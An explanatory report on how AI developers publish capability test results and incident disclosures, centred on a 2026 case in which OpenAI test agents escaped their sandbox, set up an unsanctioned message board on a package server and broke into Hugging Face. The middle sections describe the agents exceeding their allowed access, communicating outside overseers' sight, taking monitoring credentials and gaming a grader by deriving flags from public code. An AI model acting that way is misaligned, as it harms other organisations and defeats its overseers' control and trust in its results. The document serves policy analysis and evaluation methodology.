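# Publishing AI safety test results and early findings about AI incidents

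## Background: tests, incidents and the July 2026 case

AI developers test what their models can do, mostly before release, and publish part of what they find. Some of these tests measure dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and occasionally a model being tested reaches systems that nobody intended it to access. The developer then has to write an account of what happened, whom it affected and what remains unknown, often while investigators are still at work. Practices for reporting both test results and incidents are still new and inconsistent.

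In July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is unusually well documented.

### Capability tests and sandboxes

A capability test measures what a model can do at its best. In most cyber tests, the model works as an agent, a running copy that uses tools such as a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Testers try to get its best performance through their choice of prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. This is called elicitation, and doing it poorly makes a model look weaker than it is.

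*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents the test that OpenAI was running in July. The test has 898 tasks, all built from real software flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's browser and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. An agent receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn these into a working attack on a target that the testers have set up. To prove that the attack worked, the agent must capture a secret string, the "flag", which it can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. In the published version, a second AI system also checks the transcript, the stored record of the agent's run, to confirm that the agent used the intended flaw. This check guards against reward hacking, which means getting a high score by means the task's designers did not intend.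 With two hours per task, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, the best results in the paper.

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with safeguards off. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitors and other measures that limit what a released model does. With them on, a cyber test would largely measure the safeguards, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. OpenAI says in its technical report on the July incident that it ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products because it wants to know the underlying ability and design protections to match. Safeguards also sometimes fail, so it is useful for a developer to know what could happen if they did.

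Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when the company's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the records of the July attack, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

When testers turn safeguards off, they rely more on the sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a model's actions away from other systems and the internet. The isolation is rarely complete. Many tasks require the agent to install software, so OpenAI let its sandboxes reach one internal package server, which fetched software from outside for them. The server ran Artifactory, made by the company JFrog. Some other training and test runs had limited web access under central controls.

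A containment test checks whether a model can or will get out of a sandbox. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* describes one with 18 scenarios, built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. The testers tell the agent to break out of an inner sandbox, which they place inside a second, hardened one so that the agent stays contained if it succeeds. During development, one model found a way out that the designers had not planned, which supports using the second sandbox.

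Telling an agent to escape can show that it is able to, but not whether it tends to escape without being told. An agent that escapes while working on something else has shown both the ability and the tendency.

A containment failure happens when a model acts outside the environment meant to contain it, whether or not anyone was testing containment. The July incident was a containment failure during a capability test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack the targets inside the sandbox, and had not asked them to leave it.

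### System cards and their readers

Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a document released with a model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. System cards developed from model cards, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Model cards were meant to be "short (one to two page) records" of a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people, after researchers had shown that commercial face recognition did worse on darker-skinned women. In February 2022, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta proposed "System Cards" in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* to describe a whole product, including its components, how they interact and what data they use. According to Fakier's *System Cards Go Hard*, OpenAI adopted the name for its image generator DALL·E 2 that year and for GPT-4 in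 March 2023, and Anthropic followed. The documents also became longer. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) notes that technical reports like GPT-4's can exceed 50 dense pages. Companies also use the name for different kinds of documents. When Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) surveyed them in *Blueprints of Trust*, Meta had 22 system cards explaining products such as the Facebook feed to general users, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards reported safety tests of new models. Google still mostly published model cards.

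Developers publish a system card when they release a model. The model that did most of the damage in July was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it was not going to get one. Outsiders had to learn about it another way, and they did not all need the same information.

Organisations that a model has broken into need more specific information than anyone else, and they need it sooner. They need to know which accounts, keys and machines the model accessed, over what period, and what traces to look for in their own logs. They also have people of their own to warn, such as users and customers. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, promised to contact affected partners and customers directly, and reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose model was responsible.

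The makers of flawed software need a technical description detailed enough to reproduce the flaw. They need it privately because it could also help an attacker until a fix is released. OpenAI reported flaws in Artifactory to JFrog and worked with the company to reproduce them and check the patches.

Regulators mainly need consistency. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) says they "cannot reliably assess governance or safety without consistent reporting", and that hospitals, schools and public agencies using the models lack a clear view of the risks and of what changes between versions. Researchers care more about test conditions. A figure like 157 out of 898 is useful to them only if it is reported with the model version, the tools, the time limit and the state of the safeguards.

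Members of the public mostly want to know whether the incident touched their data, what they should do, and how worried to be about the technology in general. Mitchell and colleagues added that people harmed by a model can use published information to seek a remedy. One document will not serve all these purposes well, and some of the information JFrog needed in July would have been dangerous to publish in a blog post.

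### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August 2026, together with a shorter account for general readers, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day, two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released a 91-page analysis of the events of 7–13 July, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

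The intrusion involved two models of comparable scale. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, did most of it. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, running with reduced safeguards.

The events began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent lacked a file that its task required, so it left a note on the package server asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. OpenAI had not enabled communication between these agents. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an improvised message board. They did this using the shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, without exploiting a software flaw. By 26 May agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal OpenAI team noticed some of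 the message-board activity and some of the forbidden internet access.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package server and kept them into July. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

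Heavy agent traffic caused a server outage late on 4 July. The next day responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the server offline. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running on 6 July and told JFrog about the flaw behind the compromise. Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents regained internet access within minutes after 00:00 UTC on 8 July by exploiting a zero-day in the package server, a flaw the software's maker did not yet know about. That afternoon they set up a new message board. On 9 July agents took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and began using it as a relay. Modal has said its own platform was not compromised.

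By then, agents in several test runs had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. On 10 July, one of these agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's own infrastructure ran from 11 to 13 July. Early on 11 July, an agent obtained internal credentials from the company's systems. At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face production worker, which processes datasets for the site. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access across several of the company's server clusters. On 12 July, they collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the staff messaging platform, and copied private data. On 13 July, they downloaded source code and altered one private code repository, but the change never reached the live site.

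In all, agents ran code on 41 of these server workers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. The research model carried out the main chain of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of these attacks on a different worker and copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it without knowing where it came from. In its public notice of 16 July, it described an autonomous agent system that had left more than 17,000 recorded events, and said it did not yet know which model the system used. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the intrusion one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

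Shortly after noon on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected to the package server. Agents had turned back to the company's internal systems, and by the end of the day they had gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Another internal model, separate from the two in the Hugging Face intrusion, also regained administrator rights over the package server that day, using material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, but the alert had not yet been connected to the Hugging Face intrusion.

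Responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the intrusion, in a statement it labelled preliminary.

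By 23 July OpenAI had shut down nearly all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. It found no effect on its customers' data or its products. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that some of their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

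## What the law requires developers to disclose

Developers of the most capable models must disclose how they assessed a model's risks when they release it, and must report serious incidents to an authority. As of December 2026, both duties are in force in California and the European Union. New York has passed a law containing both, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators wrote all three laws before July 2026, and the definitions in them do not fit an event like the Hugging Face intrusion well.

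### Publishing test results at release

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. OpenAI and Anthropic are both well above that revenue threshold.

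A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, the report must cover the model's capabilities, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results and describe any part that outsiders played, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Developers can meet these requirements in a system card, which began as a voluntary practice.

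SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A developer can satisfy the law with a summary of how it assessed such risks. It does not have to disclose the time limits, tools or number of attempts behind a test score, which are the details researchers need most.

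New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will add little to California's disclosure requirements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that the law requires the same transparency reports as California's. The Act also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company and its owners but does not cover test results.

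In the EU, developers disclose more to regulators than to the public. The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A separate, voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, sets out how providers can meet these duties. For each such model, signatories send a Safety and Security Model Report covering its evaluations and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

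All these documents accompany a release, so none would have covered the research model behind most of the July intrusion. SB 53 has one provision that covers unreleased models. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential, so the public would not learn of a dangerous prototype from them.

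### Which incidents are reportable

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. The statute lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
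- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm. The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The statute applies the 15-day duty to all frontier developers, as Brookings also says, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as applying only to large developers.

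The incident report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to give a cause, and it may file an amended report if it learns more. The public sees almost none of this, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, Cal OES must also publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information from the reports.

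In New York, frontier developers will have to report incidents to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. According to Morrison Foerster, the report must include the same four items as in California, so it also doesn't have to identify the incident's cause. The law firm Davis Polk adds that a new office within the department will be able to approve federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports.

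The EU has a broader definition but a vaguer one. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act tells providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes the definition in Article 3(49). It covers a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
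- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper add that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, which industry has widely criticised. For example, the Act does not define how much harm to property is "serious".

The Code of Practice replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The first report can be incomplete, but the company must send an updated report at least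 every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final one within 60 days of resolving it. The Code requires much more information than the American laws do, including the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause.

The Commission's reporting template makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the Code contains a similar statement. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Code also uses a lower category, the "near miss", which does not appear in the Act. A near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report, but not to file an incident report.

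### The deadlines applied to the July intrusion

OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, and its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. The table counts each deadline from both dates, as if the event qualified under every rule. The table also includes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress.

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Time allowed | From 19 July | From 20 July |
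|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger to people | In force | 24 hours | 20 July | 21 July |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | 72 hours | 22 July | 23 July |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, signed by OpenAI | 5 days | 24 July | 25 July |
| EU Code, harm to property or rights | Voluntary, signed by OpenAI | 15 days | 3 August | 4 August |
| SB 53, other critical safety incidents | In force | 15 days | 3 August | 4 August |
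| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | 15 days | 3 August | 4 August |

The second date fits the EU Code better, because on 19 July OpenAI did not yet know that its models had broken into another company. All these dates fall long before 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report. A company in the same position would have to file early in its investigation.

It is doubtful that OpenAI had to file in California. It lost control of its models, but no one has reported a death or an injury, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. The remaining possible ground for filing is deception of the developer. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the secrets they read inside OpenAI included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. ExploitGym was designed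 to measure hacking, so the exception for evaluations "designed to elicit" deception probably does not apply. But a regulator would still have to show that the agents used deceptive techniques, and using a stolen password might not count. The regulator would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If it does count, the deadline could have come much earlier. OpenAI's responders discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over the package server, which would put the 15-day deadline at 20 July. Counting from the alert of 27 June, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the intrusion into Hugging Face. By late June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and use the package server as a message board. Seeing this probably did not amount to discovering a critical safety incident, because a regulator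 would still have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Still, a report about the package server might have prompted someone to ask whether the tests should continue.

New York's law would probably give a similar result, since it uses California's definition of catastrophic risk.

The case for a duty to report is stronger in the EU. The agents copied private data from Hugging Face, which may have breached data protection law, and EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Taking over production servers and downloading private code could also count as serious harm to property. The intrusion clearly resembles a "serious cybersecurity breach", which the Code gives companies five days to report. But the Act's own definition does not mention cyberattacks, so a company could dispute whether it must report a breach that causes no other serious harm. *The EU AI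 Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

### What OpenAI reported

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (18 September) states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefed the Commission on their incidents by 31 July, according to the Reuters journalist Foo (2026). Neither source gives the filing date, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

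Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported a second incident, in which its agents took over a German-language website in May and used it as a message board. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, asked about the case on 7 September, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Hennis took this to mean a report about the website, but Euractiv later found that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report instead.

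Euractiv also found that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had said that OpenAI agents targeted the registry in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm the claim about the flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI.

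Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is easy to defend for the German website because, as Hennis points out, no one died, critical infrastructure kept running, and agents filling a dormant website with chatter is far from serious harm to property. But the website and RubyGems cases were early signs of the behaviour that reached Hugging Face in July. A law that requires reports only after serious harm will not cover many such signs.

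In California, the confidentiality rule means that a report to Cal OES could exist without the public knowing about it.

### Whether the laws cover internal tests

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its release. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from these exclusions and the Act's definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" that the reporting duty may not begin until a company puts the model on the market, which OpenAI never intended to do with its research model.

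Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, also says the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to a Euronews article quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development.

The Commission reads the law differently. An official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. It also noted that the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

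The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release and use, which would make little sense if the Act exempted everything before release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion, was also on sale already. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a separate version with reduced safeguards, and that this model did only a small part of the damage.

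The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A third argument is that OpenAI's testing falls under this exclusion because Hugging Face's servers were real. It is weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned one.

The Commission has a reasonable case that OpenAI had to manage the risks of its tests, but a weaker one that OpenAI had to report an accident involving an unreleased model. Companies can avoid the legal question by reporting anyway, as OpenAI did, but a company that chose not to report would have a serious legal argument.

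California's SB 53 has only a narrow exception for tests, which covers those designed to elicit deception. Its definition of a frontier developer includes companies that have only begun training a model, and anyone reporting an incident must state whether it involved internal use. Most test accidents fall outside the law because they cause less harm than it requires.

The gap could be widest in the proposed federal law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to require companies to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Covered incidents include a model concealing its actions from monitoring, interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction,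 or pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Several of these could describe what happened in July, but the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.

Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, concluded that an event identical to the Hugging Face intrusion would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers. The reporting duty depends on the same definition, so it would not apply either.

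The exclusion arguably stopped applying once the agents were running commands on another company's servers, because the bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a "controlled environment" and OpenAI did not control those servers. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define or limit to controlled environments. OpenAI's test was still running throughout the intrusion, so a court could easily find that the agents' actions occurred within it. The bill would let the department update the definitions of the companies and systems it covers, but not the definition of an incident.

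The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so the exclusion was probably written for tests that stay contained. It makes sense for those tests, because developers often provoke dangerous behaviour on purpose and reporting every instance would overwhelm the department. Congress could keep the exclusion for contained tests and end it wherever a model acts on systems outside the test. The public would still see little, because the bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information laws.

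### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's reporting duty applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. The obligations for general-purpose models began in 2025, but the Commission gained its powers to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. By then, the Code's five-day deadline had passed but its 15-day deadline had not. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales. In serious cases, the AI Office can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if the dialogues do not resolve its concerns.

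The AI Office soon moved on to formal requests for information. According to Huxiu, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed on 29 August that the office had sent them to several providers of the most advanced models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Virkkunen told the Act's panel of scientific advisers on 9 October that one subject of the requests was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The other subjects were external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

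Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Anthropic's case involved unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the office judged insufficient. Virkkunen's scientific advisers were concerned that many incidents may go unreported.

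On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January (summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they affected organisations in the EU. They dated the requests to October, so there may have been a second round after the one in August. The sources also said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Such a case would rest on the duty to manage risks, so the Commission would not have to prove that anyone reported late. As of 6 December the Commission had opened no formal investigation, and a spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

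## Reporting the results of a capability test

The laws let developers decide how much detail to publish about each test, but a model's score can depend heavily on the test's setup and scoring rules. GPT-5.5's published score on ExploitGym is 120 tasks out of 898, or 13%. With OpenAI's default safety filters on, the same model solved none. If the published score had included every captured flag, regardless of which flaw the agent used, it would have been 210, or 23%. All three figures are correct, and a reader who sees only a percentage can't tell which one it is.

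### The model and its safeguards

A report should identify the exact version of the model, because developers often use one name for several versions. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode differs slightly from the version available to programmers. It adds that the output in OpenAI's tests may differ slightly from the output of its products. Newer versions are also not always stronger. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. The newer model often stopped early after judging a flaw impossible to exploit.

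Whether the safeguards were on or off matters even more. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's filters back on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it had used any tools in 88% of runs. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their proposal for a reporting standard, that publishing only results with safeguards on makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them.

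The phrase "safeguards off" also needs explaining, because under Wang and colleagues' arrangement with the developers, the filters were off but the models kept the refusals they learn in training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, which count as failures in its score.

### Elicitation, time and attempts

Wang and colleagues gave every agent the same prompt, except that Claude Mythos Preview also received a file of extra instructions. Some of its lead over GPT-5.5 may come from that file. The paper mentions the file, so readers can take its possible effect into account.

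The time limit affects some models more than others. When Wang and colleagues extended it from two hours to six, Opus 4.6 levelled off at about 15 solved tasks within the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, with no clear plateau. The two-hour score therefore underestimates what Mythos Preview can do, although it is a fair measure of Opus 4.6.

The number of attempts can matter as much. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Readers can't calculate one figure from the other. If Sol had a 55.9% chance on each task, it would have solved 1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴, or about 96%, within four independent attempts. The actual figure is much lower because Sol solves some tasks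 nearly every time and others almost never.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models, reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten long attack scenarios, and at least once in nine of the ten. The average is more useful for judging how reliable the model is, but the "at least once" figure is often better for judging danger, because an attacker can usually try again.

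OpenAI also says in its announcement that each score is the highest a model reached at any level of reasoning effort. The highest score suits a test of what a model can do at its best, but it also reflects some luck, so the developer should report how many settings it tried.

### Tasks, scoring and cheating

Old test material can inflate a score because the model may have read about it during training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's browser. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that this score pools five attempts per flaw. To check for memorised answers, OpenAI built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new version, and Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original. Harder flaws or different scoring may explain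 part of the drop, so it doesn't measure memorisation alone, but reporting only the 100% would give readers a very different picture of the model.

A small change in a test's format can hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. The example concerns the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about fixing problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a multiple-choice version with one correct option per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran its recommended version, in which the model must pick out every correct option. o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

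ExploitGym shows why the scoring rule matters for agents. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but in 90 cases it did not use the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226, with 69 such cases. Usually the agent had found a more powerful flaw nearby and switched to it. Wang and colleagues consider this an important sign of ability, which seems right, since finding a new flaw can be harder than exploiting a given one. They still exclude these cases from the main score because the test is meant to measure whether a model can exploit a particular flaw.

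An agent can also capture a flag without attacking anything. In July, OpenAI's agents worked out the expected flags from ExploitGym's public code. OpenAI says its own grader did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so these answers would have counted as successes. A report should give separate figures for flags captured through the assigned flaw, through another flaw, and without any attack. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents had also cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

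When a second AI system checks the results, readers need to know how accurate it is. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 successful runs. The judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, and the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Both times it disagreed, the Claude judge had wrongly accepted a run that used an unrelated flaw. Only the Claude judge checked Mythos Preview's results. At that error rate, about five of the model's 157 successes would be wrong, too few to change the ranking.

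Some tasks may also be broken. Many of ExploitGym's flaws come from automated tools that search for inputs that crash a program, and a flaw that crashes a program does not always let an attacker take control of it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may make some tasks impossible, and they do not have a working solution for every task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the assigned flaw. The estimate assumes that the programs' standard defences are off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a blog post by abstatisticalconsulting, who learned this from Wang and colleagues by email. The share is probably higher with the defences on.

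If a report doesn't say that some tasks in the test were impossible, readers will attribute the whole gap between the score and 100% to the model's limits. Impossible tasks can also affect how agents behave, and they may have contributed to the July incident.

### Uncertainty, human baselines and risk thresholds

OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 30.3% on ExploitGym and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 30.4%. The two models are tied, because they differ by one task out of 898 and the margin of error on each score is about three percentage points. Astra's 42.4% is a real improvement, because it leads Sol by 12 points and the margin of error on that lead is about four points.

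Small tests have much larger margins of error. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 includes a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model gets half of them right, the margin is 17 percentage points in each direction. Reed and colleagues add that the report gives no example question, so readers can't tell whether the test measures recall of facts or planning ability.

A human baseline helps readers judge what a score means in practice. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results in chemistry and biology only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took a harder version of the test than the model did.

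A report should also state which risk threshold the test applies to, and which result would show that the model has crossed it. Otherwise the developer can decide what counts as dangerous after seeing the score. ExploitGym's main results are for programs with their standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues reran the solved tasks with defences on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of the 157 it had solved, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. These lower figures are the relevant ones for a threshold about attacks on well-defended systems.

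OpenAI says Astra has reached "Critical", a cybersecurity threshold in its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also describes expert assessments in which Astra used previously unknown flaws to break into hardened browsers. These assessments are more direct evidence of whether Astra has reached the threshold than a score of 42.4%.

### An example: 350 successes on ExploitGym

Suppose a new model captured 350 flags, and assume for now that it used the assigned flaw every time. Its score depends on which tasks are counted.

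| Tasks counted | Number | Score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 898 | 39% | 36–42% |
| Tasks that OpenAI's models had ever solved | 700 | 50% | 46–54% |
| Possible tasks, if 30% are impossible | 629 | 56% | 52–60% |
| Possible tasks, if 40% are impossible | 539 | 65% | 61–69% |

The second row leaves out 198 tasks because OpenAI found that none of its models had ever answered them correctly before the incident. This overstates the new model's performance, because some of those tasks may be possible but very hard. The number of tasks counted also changes whenever a model solves one of the excluded tasks, so scores from different months are not comparable.

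OpenAI's figure of 700 solved tasks conflicts with the estimate that no more than 629 are possible, probably because OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag. If the estimate is right, the models got at least 71 of the 700 flags without using the assigned flaw.

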